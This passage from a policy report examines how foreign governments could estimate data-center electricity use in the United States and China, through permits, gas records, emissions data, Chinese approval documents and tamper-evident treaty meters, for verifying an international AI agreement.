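In the NAACP's continuing lawsuit over the temporary turbines, a federal judge ruled on October 30 that the turbines are not exempt from permits as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's contrary view did not bind the court, as Stan reports. The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security, but the court refused on October 19. The department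 has also filed a separate claim against the NAACP, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). It has appealed to the Fifth Circuit over its request to join the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

If other courts agree with the October ruling, companies will find it harder to build a large power plant from trailer-mounted generators without leaving a public permit record. The Justice Department's position suggests that the US government might be reluctant to let foreign inspectors see such a plant.

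### Air permits

An air permit is usually the best public description of an on-site plant. It typically lists the number, type, capacity and fuel of the generators, and any limit on their operating hours. States normally publish a draft for comment, so a foreign analyst can often read it before the plant opens. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, from gas turbine permits, land use maps and images of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

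The figures in a permit are maximums. Regulators generally calculate a plant's emissions as if every generator ran at full power all year, unless the owner accepts a lower limit. On that basis the permanent plant at Southaven could generate

1,200 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 10.5 TWh a year.

Under the same permit, the plant would generate 6.8 TWh if eight of the 41 turbines were spares and the others averaged 80% of their capacity. That is about a third less than if all 41 ran constantly at full capacity.

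A permit for backup generators can also indicate how much power a data center will take from the grid, because owners usually size these generators to carry most or all of the site's load. AVAIO's 150 MW of diesel engines is only a rough guide, since some owners install spare engines and others leave part of the load without backup.

### Gas consumption

Fuel is a better measure of what a plant actually generates, because a turbine has to burn gas for every megawatt-hour. Engineers call the energy in the fuel needed to generate one kilowatt-hour (kWh) the heat rate and measure it in British thermal units (Btu). A plant generating 500 MW with a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kWh burns

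500,000 kW × 9,000 Btu per kWh = 4,500 million Btu an hour.

A cubic foot of American pipeline gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so over a day the plant needs

4,500 million Btu × 24 ÷ 1,037 ≈ 104 million cubic feet.

A plant this size would normally have a dedicated pipeline connection, with a meter that measures the flow to within about 1%, since the gas company bills from it. The owner could not easily avoid the meter, because bringing in the same amount as liquefied gas would take about 125 tanker trucks a day.

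An inspector with the meter's records could reverse the calculation:

average power = gas energy per hour ÷ heat rate

Most of the error comes from the heat rate. If the inspector knew only that the site used 104 million cubic feet of gas a day, the power estimate would depend heavily on the type of generator assumed. The heat rates below are typical values, except for the 9,000 used in the worked example.

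| Generator | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant, which reuses the turbines' exhaust heat | 6,500 | 692 MW |
| Piston engines | 8,500 | 529 MW |
| Worked example | 9,000 | 500 MW |
| Small trailer-mounted turbines | 11,000 | 409 MW |

An air permit would narrow this range by identifying the equipment. However, manufacturers' specifications often leave out the heat carried away by water vapor in the exhaust. American gas companies include that heat, which makes their figure for the gas's energy content about 11% higher. If the 9,000 Btu came from a specification that leaves it out, the plant would burn about 115 million cubic feet a day. Turbines are also less efficient at part load, and an islanded site may run many of them that way so that the rest can take over if one fails.

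FERC requires interstate pipelines to post on their websites the volume of gas scheduled each day at each delivery point. If an on-site power plant is the only customer at its delivery point, anyone, including a foreign government, can follow its fuel use from day to day. Scheduled volumes differ a little from metered ones, but companies have to settle the differences, so the error should be small over a month.

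The postings are much less informative when a plant buys from a local gas utility, because the delivery point then serves a whole town. A pipeline that stays within one state may not publish them. FERC tried to make large intrastate pipelines post similar data, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2011. This gap is serious in Texas, which has a large intrastate gas network and many planned AI campuses.

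### Emissions and heat

Emissions monitors can serve as a check on the gas figures. Burning natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so the 500 MW plant emits

4,500 × 117 ≈ 527,000 pounds, or 263 short tons, an hour.

A monitor that measures carbon dioxide and gas flow in a generator's exhaust stack gives an independent estimate of the fuel burned. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes such data hourly for most large power plants. But the main program that collects these data is aimed at generators above 25 MW that produce electricity for sale, so it may not cover a fleet of smaller turbines that serves only its owner.

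State agreements to monitor emissions can fill the gap. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*, reports that the company accepted monitoring at Southaven in July. To estimate output, an inspector would want hourly carbon dioxide readings. Nitrogen oxides matter more to the neighbors, but they are a poor guide to output because emissions vary with the type of turbine, its pollution controls and how hard it is running.

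Satellites can detect some pollution without the operator's help. ARI cites an independent satellite analysis that found a 79% rise in peak pollutants near Colossus 1. This is evidence that something nearby was burning a lot of fuel, but that part of Memphis has other industrial sites, and no one could calculate the turbines' output in megawatts from the rise.

Heat is better evidence that a particular turbine is running. A turbine that burns 9,000 Btu of fuel per kWh turns about 38% of the fuel's energy into electricity, because one kWh equals 3,412 Btu. A plant generating 500 MW therefore releases about 820 MW of heat, most of it through a few hot exhaust stacks. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP jointly with the Southern Environmental Law Center, has published thermal drone footage showing turbines running at Southaven.

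A hot stack does not show whether the turbine is at half or full power, and one drone flight captures only a few minutes. An owner who knew the time of the next flight could turn some turbines off. Drones also have to fly close to the site. Government thermal satellites such as Landsat have pixels about 100 meters wide, too coarse to separate adjacent turbines, though a few commercial satellites have much finer resolution.

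### Equipment orders

Records of equipment orders can reveal an on-site power plant before the equipment arrives. Publicly traded turbine suppliers, such as Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which supplies turbines to xAI, must tell investors about their most important contracts. A supplier's filing may give the total megawatts and the contract's length even when the data center company publishes nothing.

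Turbine orders don't reliably show where the turbines are. xAI bought some of its turbines and leased others, and a trailer-mounted turbine can move to another site or customer when its lease ends. An order for 500 MW also includes spares. If an agreement required owners to declare each turbine's serial number, inspectors could partly solve this problem by checking the numbers against the manufacturer's records and the machines on site.

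### Do the federal power plant forms cover islanded sites?

EIA already collects much of what a verifier would want to know about ordinary power plants. An August 2025 Federal Register notice describes the three relevant forms. Form EIA-860 collects details of existing and planned generators once a year, and Form EIA-860M updates the status of those due to start within 12 months. Form EIA-923 records how much electricity each plant generated and the fuel it burned. EIA publishes most of this data plant by plant, so it reveals far more than the utilities' sales figures.

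Suppose the permanent Southaven plant reported 6.8 TWh on Form 923. Dividing by 8,760 hours would give an average output of 776 MW, a figure that no permit or turbine count could provide. The form's supplement also asks some plants that do not belong to utilities where their electricity came from and where it went. With those answers an analyst could calculate

site's use = on-site generation + grid purchases − sales to others

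and would no longer need to guess how much of the plant's output went to the computers.

However, the forms probably do not cover islanded sites, which have no grid connection. EIA's instructions have long limited both forms to plants of at least 1 MW where the generators, or the facility that contains them, connect to the public grid. A facility that can only draw power from the grid still counts as connected, so a data center that runs its own turbines alongside a utility supply should report.

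EIA may close this gap. In the Federal Register notice, it proposed surveying more plants "to ensure that all new generating units are accounted for", but it did not say that islanded plants would be included. A site like Vantage's in Virginia is a difficult case even under a broader rule, since it is islanded now but is meant to connect later. The proposed data center survey, Form EIA-872, might be a better way to collect this information because it would survey data centers rather than power plants.

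The figures can also come too late, because most plants file Form 923 only once a year. EIA expects about 11,100 respondents to file it annually and about 3,600 to file it monthly. A temporary turbine could arrive, run for ten months and leave before its first annual figures came out. The owner also supplies the numbers in all these forms, so a foreign government would want to compare them with gas deliveries or have an agreement that puts meters on the generators.

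### Solar, fuel cells and nuclear

Most on-site generation uses gas, but a site could use another power source that leaves no gas record. Solar panels with batteries would be the easiest of these to spot. If the panels averaged 25% of their capacity over the year, a site that needed a steady 500 MW would need 2,000 MW of them. At about 6 acres per megawatt, they would cover 12,000 acres, or 19 square miles. The site would also need about 8,000 MWh of batteries to get through a 16-hour night, and more for cloudy weather.

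An analyst could measure the area of solar panels in a satellite image and use weather data to estimate how much electricity they could have generated. This would be an upper limit on the solar power the facility used, because the owner may waste surplus power on sunny days when the batteries are full. A solar farm near a data center may also sell its power to the grid, so the analyst would have to trace the cables or find the sales contract to learn whether the data center uses it.

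Fuel cells convert gas to electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit very little nitrogen oxide, so they may need only a simple air permit or none at all, and they have no hot turbine exhaust. At a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh, 500 MW of fuel cells would still use about 81 million cubic feet of gas a day, a quarter less than the turbines in the earlier example. A pipeline meter would show this use, but an inspector who mistook the fuel cells for turbines would underestimate their output.

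Nuclear reactors are the hardest on-site generators to build in secret and, in the United States, among the easiest to monitor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes license applications and posts each commercial power reactor's power level daily, as a percentage of its maximum. A reactor typically runs 18 to 24 months between refuelings, so fuel deliveries don't show its daily output, but its waste heat is roughly twice its electrical output and must be released into a river, a lake or the air.

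The published figures do not show who uses the electricity. A 1,000 MW reactor running at full power could be sending 500 MW to the data center next door, or none. An inspector would need readings from the line between them to tell which.

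## What can be learned about electricity use in China

China probably measures its data centers' electricity use as thoroughly as the United States does, but it publishes far less about individual sites. Chinese grid companies do not have to justify their investments in public hearings, so China has no close counterpart to the Louisiana docket on Meta's campus. A foreign analyst has to combine national and local totals with documents that city governments post for other reasons, such as noise assessments for new substations.

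### Who holds the readings

Three state-owned companies run nearly all of China's public grid. State Grid serves most of the country. China Southern Power Grid serves five southern provinces and regions, including Guangdong and Guizhou. Inner Mongolia Power, owned by the regional government, serves western Inner Mongolia. National orders go to all three, including a 2025 notice on renewable energy quotas, *关于2025年可再生能源电力消纳责任权重及有关事项的通知* (National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration, 2025).

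Inner Mongolia Power, the smallest of the grid companies, is more important for AI than its size suggests. A map by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) shows China's largest data center clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, and the big Inner Mongolian cluster at Horinger is in the company's territory. An agreement that covered only State Grid's records would miss the Horinger cluster.

Each company bills its customers from meters and monitors its substations. According to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026), a State Grid researcher named Wang Zesen said that operators can see a data center's meter and the substation that supplies it, but not what the computers are doing. The public sees only totals:

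| Body | What it publishes | What it keeps private |
|---|---|---|
| Grid companies | Occasional totals for a city, province or industry | Each customer's meter readings |
| National Energy Administration | National use by sector | The detailed returns behind the totals |
| National Bureau of Statistics | Generation by larger producers | Each producer's figures |
| Provincial power exchanges | Market prices and volumes | Each company's purchases |
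| Local development and industry commissions | Some project approvals and inspection lists | Most projects' full energy reports |

Electricity prices reveal little about a single facility because they reflect supply and demand across a whole province. Yicai Global, for example, mentions negative prices in Shandong and Sichuan on windy, sunny afternoons. The electricity exchange's own records are much more detailed. Companies in Shanghai trade under their national registration code, according to the city's electricity trading plan, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *2026年上海市电力直接交易年度工作方案*. The exchange can therefore see what each company buys, although one code may cover several sites.

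Published city totals also give an idea of how detailed the private records are. Chen (2026), in *算力用电创新高 多地加码新能源,绿电直连新政开启消纳新模式*, reports that Shenzhen's data centers used 273 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or thousand megawatt-hours) between May 1 and May 27, 2026. Their average power was

273,000 MWh ÷ 648 hours ≈ 421 MW,

or about three and a half times that of the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example. The figure was public by the end of the month, and Chen also gives a growth rate for one district of the city and another for 307 data centers across Guangdong. China Southern must therefore have marked which of its meters belong to data centers, and it can add up their readings within days. The first national survey of American data centers, if it goes ahead, will produce annual figures.

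Figures for a single site are extremely rare and tend to be incomplete. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) reports that electricity use at Huawei's cloud data center in Gui'an, Guizhou, rose by 56.9% in 2025. Without the previous year's consumption, an analyst can't tell whether the increase was 10 MW or 100 MW.

### National totals that disagree

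The official series closest to data centers is "internet data services". Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026) puts it at 49.4 TWh for the first half of 2026, up 44% from a year earlier. The first half of 2025 must therefore have been

49.4 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 34.3 TWh.

If use in the second half of 2025 fell between these two figures, the total for the year was 69 to 84 TWh. But Liao (2026) reports in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时* that, according to the National Energy Administration, China's computing centers used 170 TWh in 2025, more than twice as much.

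The narrower series is probably lower because it counts only companies whose business is data services, while a bank's or phone company's own data center appears under finance or telecommunications. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) notes that official statistics often put data centers into broad technology or commercial categories, and that a data center inside a larger building may share a meter with everything else there. An analyst who took the Xinhua figure as the whole industry's electricity use would miss more than half of it.

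Estimates for different years are also hard to reconcile. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* cites a newspaper report, posted by China's State Council in 2021, that data centers used 200 TWh in 2020. The official figure for 2025 is 170 TWh, which would mean that consumption fell by 15% during a construction boom. The older figure was more probably too high or covered more equipment. Carbon Brief gives a range of 100 to 200 TWh for 2025, so outside estimates are little help in choosing between the two figures.

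The national series for generation and consumption also differ. Hu (2026), who heads energy statistics at the National Bureau of Statistics, reports that generation by larger industrial producers rose by 3.4% in the first quarter of 2026, to 2.4 trillion kWh (2,400 TWh). The National Energy Administration says that consumption rose by 5.2% in the same quarter (GMT8 Press, 2026). The bureau's series leaves out small producers, such as homes with rooftop solar panels, which explains at least part of the difference. But the growth rates differ by 1.8 percentage points, and 1.8% of 2,400 TWh is about 43 TWh, roughly what China's computing centers used in an average quarter of 2025. An analyst therefore could not find undeclared data centers by subtracting known uses from national generation.

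Wang and colleagues warn that some data center operators may underreport their electricity consumption when they face high costs or pressure from regulators. The warning is about self-reported data in general, but operators in China have some reason to underreport, because a data center that exceeds its efficiency limit may face an inspection.

### What the law says about customer data

China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires the authorities to classify data by the harm that a leak or misuse would cause. "Important data" needs extra protection, and "core data", which concerns national security or the lifelines of the economy, needs even more. Regions and ministries draw up the catalogs of important data, and a company must pass a government security assessment before sending such data abroad. The law does not single out electricity readings. One data center's monthly consumption may well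 not count as important data, but detailed readings from a provincial grid, or from a site that serves the military, probably would.

The law also forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An inspectorate under an AI agreement might not count as either, but a cautious grid company would ask for approval anyway, so the agreement should settle in advance whether approval is needed.

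The Law on Guarding State Secrets covers economic and scientific matters as well as defense. Its 2024 revision added rules on "work secrets", meaning information that could cause harm if leaked but is not a state secret. The category is vague, and an official who is unsure whether a site's power use is sensitive has good reason to withhold the data.

Officials usually don't need either law. China's rules on open government information let them withhold a company's trade secrets unless the company agrees to disclosure or the public interest requires it. The Statistics Law also bars agencies from releasing answers that identify a respondent, much as CIPSEA does in the United States. These laws constrain a grid company or a local official more than the central government, which can approve a data export, declassify a record or change the rules.

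### Documents about individual sites

#### Energy-conservation reviews

The most useful Chinese record of a planned site is the energy-conservation review (节能审查), in which officials assess how much energy a project will use and how efficiently. The Inner Mongolia government's *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) describes how the review works under a national order of the same year. A company must pass the review before building, and it may not operate a project built without one.

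The figures are usually in tons of standard coal, a Chinese accounting unit for energy of all kinds. A form for one version of the review, Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市固定资产投资项目节能审查承诺书*, has a box for data centers. It asks for the project's annual electricity use in kWh and its PUE, and it converts each kWh into 0.1229 kg of coal. On that basis, the 100,000-chip site would appear as

1.07 billion kWh × 0.1229 kg ≈ 131,500 tons a year.

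To convert the coal figure back to electricity, an analyst has to know which factor the reviewer used. The 0.1229 kg is the amount of coal with the same energy content as one kWh. Other Chinese documents count the coal that a power station would burn to generate one kWh, which is about 0.3 kg. Applying 0.3 kg to the 131,500 tons would give 438 GWh, or an average of 50 MW, when the site averages 122 MW.

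The form also shows a weakness of these records, because its figures are the developer's own forecast. It is part of a simplified procedure in which the developer promises that the figures are accurate.

Local authorities differ in how much they post. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's list of inspections for the fourth quarter of 2025, *北京市发展和改革委员会2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果*, names several data center projects and their owners, including the second phase of a computing park in Fangshan district. It gives the date and result of each inspection but no energy figures. Nobody seems to have counted how many full approvals local governments post each year, so it is unclear whether these postings are becoming rarer.

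#### Shanghai's lists of approved projects

Shanghai's industry commission chose which new data centers could have an energy allowance and published the results in *上海市经济信息化委关于支持新建数据中心项目用能指标的通知* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2021). A second list (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2023) has the same format. Each entry gives the developer, the address, the number of racks and the total power the racks are designed for.

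Many projects on these lists have exactly 3,000 racks and 18 MW. The city probably allocated capacity in standard blocks, so the entries may reflect its quotas more than the developers' plans. One developer, Lingang Computing Power, received a block for the first phase of its computing center in 2021 and another for an extension in 2023. An analyst who found only one of the lists would have counted 18 MW instead of 36 MW.

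The 18 MW is roughly the IT load. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* gives a maximum PUE of 1.25 for new large data centers in China. At that PUE, the whole building would draw 22.5 MW. The rack count is less informative. Dividing the 18 MW by it gives 6 kW per rack, but a rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips draws up to 130 kW, so an AI company could use its 18 MW with fewer than 140 such racks.

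#### A substation in Datong

Environmental assessments can reveal much larger sites. Shanxi Zhongyun Zhigu Data Technology's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (July 2026) describes a 220 kV substation for the third phase of a data center campus near Datong, in Shanxi province. The company needed the assessment because substations produce noise and electromagnetic fields and contain oil that can leak. The assessment lists the substation's cost (150 million yuan), the number of power lines, and the three 180 MVA transformers that the company will install, with space for a fourth.

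Later pages of the document, however, describe three transformers of 150 MVA. The author used this smaller size to calculate the noise and the volume of the underground pit that would catch leaking oil. A 150 MVA transformer contains 55 tons of oil, or about 61.5 cubic meters, and the planned pit holds 65 cubic meters. The text also names two other substations, probably because the author reused passages from older reports, so either transformer size could be outdated.

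The document does not say how much power the data center will use. If the transformers' useful output in megawatts is about 95% of their MVA rating, as in the earlier example, the substation could supply:

| Transformers | All in use | One kept as a spare |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 150 MVA | 428 MW | 285 MW |
| 3 × 180 MVA | 513 MW | 342 MW |
| 4 × 180 MVA, after expansion | 684 MW | 513 MW |

Allowing for a spare, the first stage will probably peak at no more than 285 to 342 MW. This range is fairly narrow, given that the document is about noise and oil. However, the document covers only the third phase, and the transformers may run well below capacity for years while the buildings fill up.

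The public version omits the coordinates and contact details, but this conceals little because it still names the campus and the township. Other agencies publish these details. PowerChina Guiyang Engineering's *关于报送《南方能源大数据中心项目水土保持方案报告书技术评审意见》的函* (2025), a review of soil erosion at a data center in Gui'an, gives the site's central point to a hundredth of a second of arc, or about 30 centimeters. An analyst could use these coordinates to find the site in satellite images and count its transformers.

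Both documents also contain a project code. The Gui'an code starts with 2209, and the local government registered the project in September 2022. The Datong code starts with 2412, followed by the official number for Datong. The codes seem to show when and where each project was registered, and each project's code should be the same on every agency's paperwork. Searching for a code might let an analyst connect an energy review, an environmental assessment and a construction permit that use slightly different names for the project.

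#### News reports, tenders and company accounts

State media sometimes publish technical details to promote a project. In a Huanqiu report on Zhongwei, the computing hub in Ningxia, the builder of one data center park says the park has an IT capacity of over 140 MW and a design PUE below 1.2. These figures suggest a maximum draw of about 168 MW, but the true maximum could be higher or lower because the capacity is a lower bound and the PUE is an upper bound. The park may also be unfinished.

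Other articles give a percentage of a site's electricity use but not the total. Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025) reports that wind, solar and batteries at Tencent's data center in Huailai, Hebei, can meet 15% of the site's annual demand. An analyst who could estimate their annual output from satellite images could divide it by 0.15 to estimate the site's total use. If they generated 90 GWh a year, the site would use 600 GWh, an average of 68 MW.

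Grid companies also invite bids for new substations and equipment. Wang Zesen told Yicai Global that connecting a data center to a substation of 220 kV or more takes at least three to five years, so these tenders can appear long before a site opens. But a tender for a public substation may not name the customer. Data center companies listed abroad must report their capacity to investors. GDS, which appears on Shanghai's 2023 list under its Chinese name, trades in New York and Hong Kong. These companies' reports mostly give totals across many sites, and the state-owned telecom companies that run much of the country's computing have even less reason to describe individual buildings.

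National planning makes it easier to search for undeclared data centers. A 2024 Chinese government action plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, steers large new data centers into clusters at eight national computing hubs. It aimed for the hubs to receive at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. Wang (2026), in *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群*, reports that electricity use at the Inner Mongolia hub grew by an average of 66.5% a year over three years, or to about 4.6 times its starting level, but doesn't give that level. An analyst would still have to search the rest of the country, since the plan's target could leave up to 40% of new computing capacity outside the hubs.

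### Direct green power and captive plants

Chinese data centers rely mainly on the public grid, according to Rystad Energy. The government is now encouraging them to buy directly from wind and solar farms, an arrangement called direct green-power supply (绿电直连). The first national rules, in the National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *关于有序推动绿电直连发展有关事项的通知* (2025), allow a wind, solar or biomass plant to supply a single customer over a dedicated line, which makes the electricity physically traceable.

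Most such projects would also have a grid connection. The plant connects on the customer's side of the grid meter, so the meter does not record the power the plant supplies to the site. The same is true of American data centers that run their own turbines in parallel with the grid.

The grid company should know the full amount of electricity a project uses. A national pricing notice from later in 2025 requires it to install separate meters at each project for generation, the customer's own use, storage and the grid connection. That should give it more complete records than utilities usually have in the United States, where a utility may have no meter on a customer's turbines.

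Off-grid projects are harder to monitor. The Inner Mongolia government's *内蒙古自治区单一电力用户绿电直连项目开发建设实施方案（试行）* (2026) requires them to be able to run entirely on their own, with no electrical link to the public grid, so the grid company would have no boundary meter there. Local officials would still know the site existed, because a new customer must have its project approved or registered before it can use direct supply.

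In May 2026 the national authorities extended the scheme to groups of customers and, according to Chen, made computing facilities a priority. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026) explains that residential and agricultural users generally cannot take part. The boundary reading is even less informative when customers share a line, since a data center and a battery factory could be behind the same meter.

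The rules do give an outsider one way to estimate a site's consumption. According to GMT8 Press, projects must use at least 60% of the electricity available from their own plant, and this must cover at least 30% of their total consumption, rising to 35% by 2030. If the plant can generate *G* in a year and the customers use *C* in total, then

0.6 × *G* ≤ *C* ≤ *G* ÷ 0.3.

A 250 MW wind and solar farm that averages 23% of its capacity generates about 500 GWh a year. If the project obeys the rules, its customers use between 300 and 1,667 GWh a year, an average of 34 to 190 MW. The range is wide, but an analyst could calculate it from a satellite image and a weather record.

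Direct supply is still small. Local authorities in 24 provincial-level regions have issued rules for direct supply to single customers, but Shanghai Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *上海市绿电直连有序发展工作方案* (2026) sets a target of only 500 MW of generating capacity by 2030. If that capacity ran at an average of 20% over the year, it would supply 100 MW, less than the 100,000-chip site uses. New data centers at the national hubs must get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, but they can meet much of this requirement by buying green power through the grid. A high green share therefore does not mean a site bypasses the grid meter.

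Coal-fired captive plants may be a greater problem for a verifier. Some Chinese aluminum smelters and chemical works have their own power stations of more than 1,000 MW. A 150 MW data center built inside such a complex could use the existing supply without applying for a new grid connection, and the extra coal use might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in production. However, the authorities know who owns these plants. Shanghai's trading plan, for example, requires the owners to buy any grid power directly on the market, and those who fail to do so without good reason must pay one and a half times the grid company's price.

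### Comparing access to the two countries

An analyst in Beijing can read thousands of pages about American data centers without leaving the office. An analyst in Washington has far less to work with, as the five tests from the start of the report show:

| Test | What Beijing can learn about a US site | What Washington can learn about a Chinese site |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Often, from state dockets, air permits and local news | Sometimes, from approval lists and environmental assessments |
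| How much power does it draw? | Planned load or generating capacity for many large sites, and actual use for a few | Design power or transformer capacity for some sites, and almost never actual use |
| How soon? | Often years before the site opens | Usually before construction, if the notice stays online |
| How independent is the source? | Mostly private utilities, which regulators and opponents can challenge | State-owned grid companies and the developers' own forecasts |
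| Who may see it? | Anyone, apart from redacted figures | Anyone who finds the notice, but officials decide what to post |

The two countries differ less in what they disclose about actual consumption. American utilities also keep customers' meter readings confidential, so neither government can normally look up how much power a site in the other country used last month. The United States discloses more about what companies plan to build, and it will disclose more about actual use if EIA publishes utilities' sales to data centers, as the new law seems to require.

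In the United States, opponents and journalists also produce evidence, such as the aerial photographs of xAI's turbines and the memo that named Amazon in Arizona. A Chinese resident can object to an environmental assessment, but few groups would risk a public campaign against a project that the central government supports.

Chinese notices are also easier to lose. Local governments often post an assessment for a short comment period and may then remove it, and some Chinese government websites block visitors from abroad. A foreign government would need to copy these pages continuously, because an assessment posted in 2026 may be gone by 2029. It would also have to guess which facilities are missing, since a data center for the military or the security services might never appear in a public notice.

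Washington therefore depends more on national technical means. Satellites can confirm that the Datong substation exists and show whether it has three transformers or four, and intelligence agencies may obtain unpublished grid records. But a government could have trouble proving an accusation based on secret sources, since it might have to reveal how it got the evidence. Beijing, by contrast, could often support a complaint about an American site by citing an American regulator.

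### What the Chinese government could share

The Chinese authorities already monitor data centers far smaller than those that would matter in an AI agreement. Beijing's city government keeps a register of data centers that use at least 5 GWh a year, an average of 0.57 MW, according to Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案（2024-2027年）*. The plan also calls for stronger online monitoring of their energy use. By comparison, PJM's proposed registry starts at a peak of 50 MW.

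The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) describes inspections of computing facilities with more than 800 racks. At 6 kW per rack, 800 racks would be about 4.8 MW. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's national handbook, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), sets out how inspectors should calculate a site's measured PUE, so their files should contain the IT load, which no grid meter could provide.

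The government can also learn about new customers early. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于进一步完善电力接入直联服务机制的通知* (2025) requires Shanghai's grid company to tell the city every month which industrial companies have asked for a new or larger connection above 500 kilovolt-amperes, or about half a megawatt. The rule covers inquiries as well as formal applications. Some data centers may not count as industrial.

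Grid companies can also measure data centers' power use over much shorter periods. During an evening peak in August 2026, 11 computing centers in northern Hebei freed more than 100 MW for other customers within about 10 minutes, according to Yicai Global. The grid company would have needed frequent readings from the sites to confirm this response.

These records are kept in several places. According to Wang and colleagues, the national planning commission, the industry ministry and regional communications offices oversee data centers, while grid companies often learn of a project only when the developer applies for a connection. Even then, the developer may provide only its own estimate of demand, with no details of the racks or cooling. Wang and colleagues recommend linking each data center's registration to its meter in the grid company's systems. This would help China's planners and also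 make it easier to answer an inspector's questions.

China could share much of this evidence for declared facilities without building anything new. The grid companies have the meter readings, the local commissions have the energy reviews, and inspectors have measured the PUE of some sites. A foreign government could compare the three for contradictions, such as a site whose review allowed 100 GWh a year but whose meter recorded 300. But all three would come from the Chinese state, which could edit them to agree before sharing them.

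## How a meter installed under an agreement would work

A state that supplies all the records can edit them to agree with each other, so a foreign government may want readings from a meter it trusts. A treaty meter is installed at a declared facility under an agreement so that the other party or an inspectorate can read it. If the meter's protections work, the host (the state where the facility is located) cannot edit the figures without the inspectorate noticing.

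Most of the equipment is ordinary. A campus that draws a steady 300 MW uses about 2.6 million MWh a year, which costs about $130 million at an assumed $50 per MWh. A half-percent metering error would change the bill by about $650,000 a year, so utilities and their customers already have good reason to measure carefully. ERCOT's *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) sets rules for the meters that ERCOT reads itself, mainly at power plants and grid batteries. The local utility normally reads a data center's meter and forwards the data to ERCOT. The rules are a useful model for a treaty meter, except that ERCOT relies on the utility to approve and certify the equipment.

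### The measuring chain

Suppose the campus draws its 300 MW through one 345 kV line. IEC (2020), the international electrical standards body, limits its standard for high-accuracy meters to networks of up to 1,000 volts. The meter therefore has to measure scaled-down copies of the line's current and voltage, which instrument transformers supply.

A current transformer on each of the line's three wires might have a ratio of 600 to 5, and a voltage transformer a ratio of 1,800 to 1. Each wire carries about 528 amps at 199,000 volts to ground, so the meter receives 4.40 amps at 110.7 volts. Power is voltage × current × power factor, as PJM's *Instrument Transformer Errors* (2016) explains. The power factor is below 1 when the current peaks earlier or later than the voltage. If it is 0.95, the meter measures

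110.7 V × 4.40 A × 0.95 ≈ 463 watts

on each wire and scales the result up:

463 W × (600 ÷ 5) × 1,800 × 3 wires ≈ 300 MW.

The multiplier for each wire is 216,000, so a wrong ratio in the settings would distort every reading. ERCOT asks the utility for the calculation behind the multiplier, a copy of the meter's program and the transformers' test certificates, and an inspectorate would want all three too.

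The wiring between the transformers and the meter also affects accuracy. ERCOT limits the voltage lost in this wiring to 0.3 volts, about 0.27% of 110.7 volts, and requires a single ground connection for each set of transformers. Pham, who wrote metering requirements for the California utility PG&E, warns that differences in ground voltage within a substation can push current through the meter and cause significant billing errors. Inspectors would therefore need to check the wiring as well as the meter.

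The meter adds up the energy flowing in each direction and stores a total for every 15 minutes. Its clock matters when inspectors add readings from several meters. In Texas, the clock has to stay within 1% of the 15-minute interval, or nine seconds. If the campus's demand jumped by 100 MW at the end of an interval, a nine-second error would change that interval's average by

100 MW × 9 seconds ÷ 900 seconds = 1 MW.

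ERCOT lets an unsynchronized clock drift by up to two minutes a week, which would raise the error to 13 MW. The energy would move into the neighboring interval, so the monthly total would hardly change, but meters whose clocks differed could show different power for the same interval. A satellite time signal at each meter would solve this.

ERCOT's meters hold at least 45 days of readings and then overwrite the oldest. If the communication link failed, inspectors who visited only every three months could lose half the record. A year of 15-minute readings is only 35,040 numbers for each quantity measured, so a treaty meter could easily store several years of readings.

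A digital signature would protect the readings after the meter has made them. The meter would use a secret key, stored inside it, to calculate a short code from each reading, its time and its sequence number. Anyone with the matching public key could check the code, and a change to the reading would make the check fail. A gap in the sequence numbers would reveal a missing reading. ERCOT requires passwords for its meters, which can be as short as four characters, but it does not require signatures. The signature method may become insecure while the agreement is still in force, so the parties should be able to replace it.

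The communication link delivers the readings promptly, but it does not have to be trustworthy if the readings are signed. When data are missing, ERCOT fills the gap with a backup meter's readings or an estimate, because it has to send out bills. An inspectorate should instead leave the gap visible and ask about it.

Seals show whether someone has opened the meter or the switches that engineers use to test it. ERCOT gives utilities uniquely numbered seals for both.

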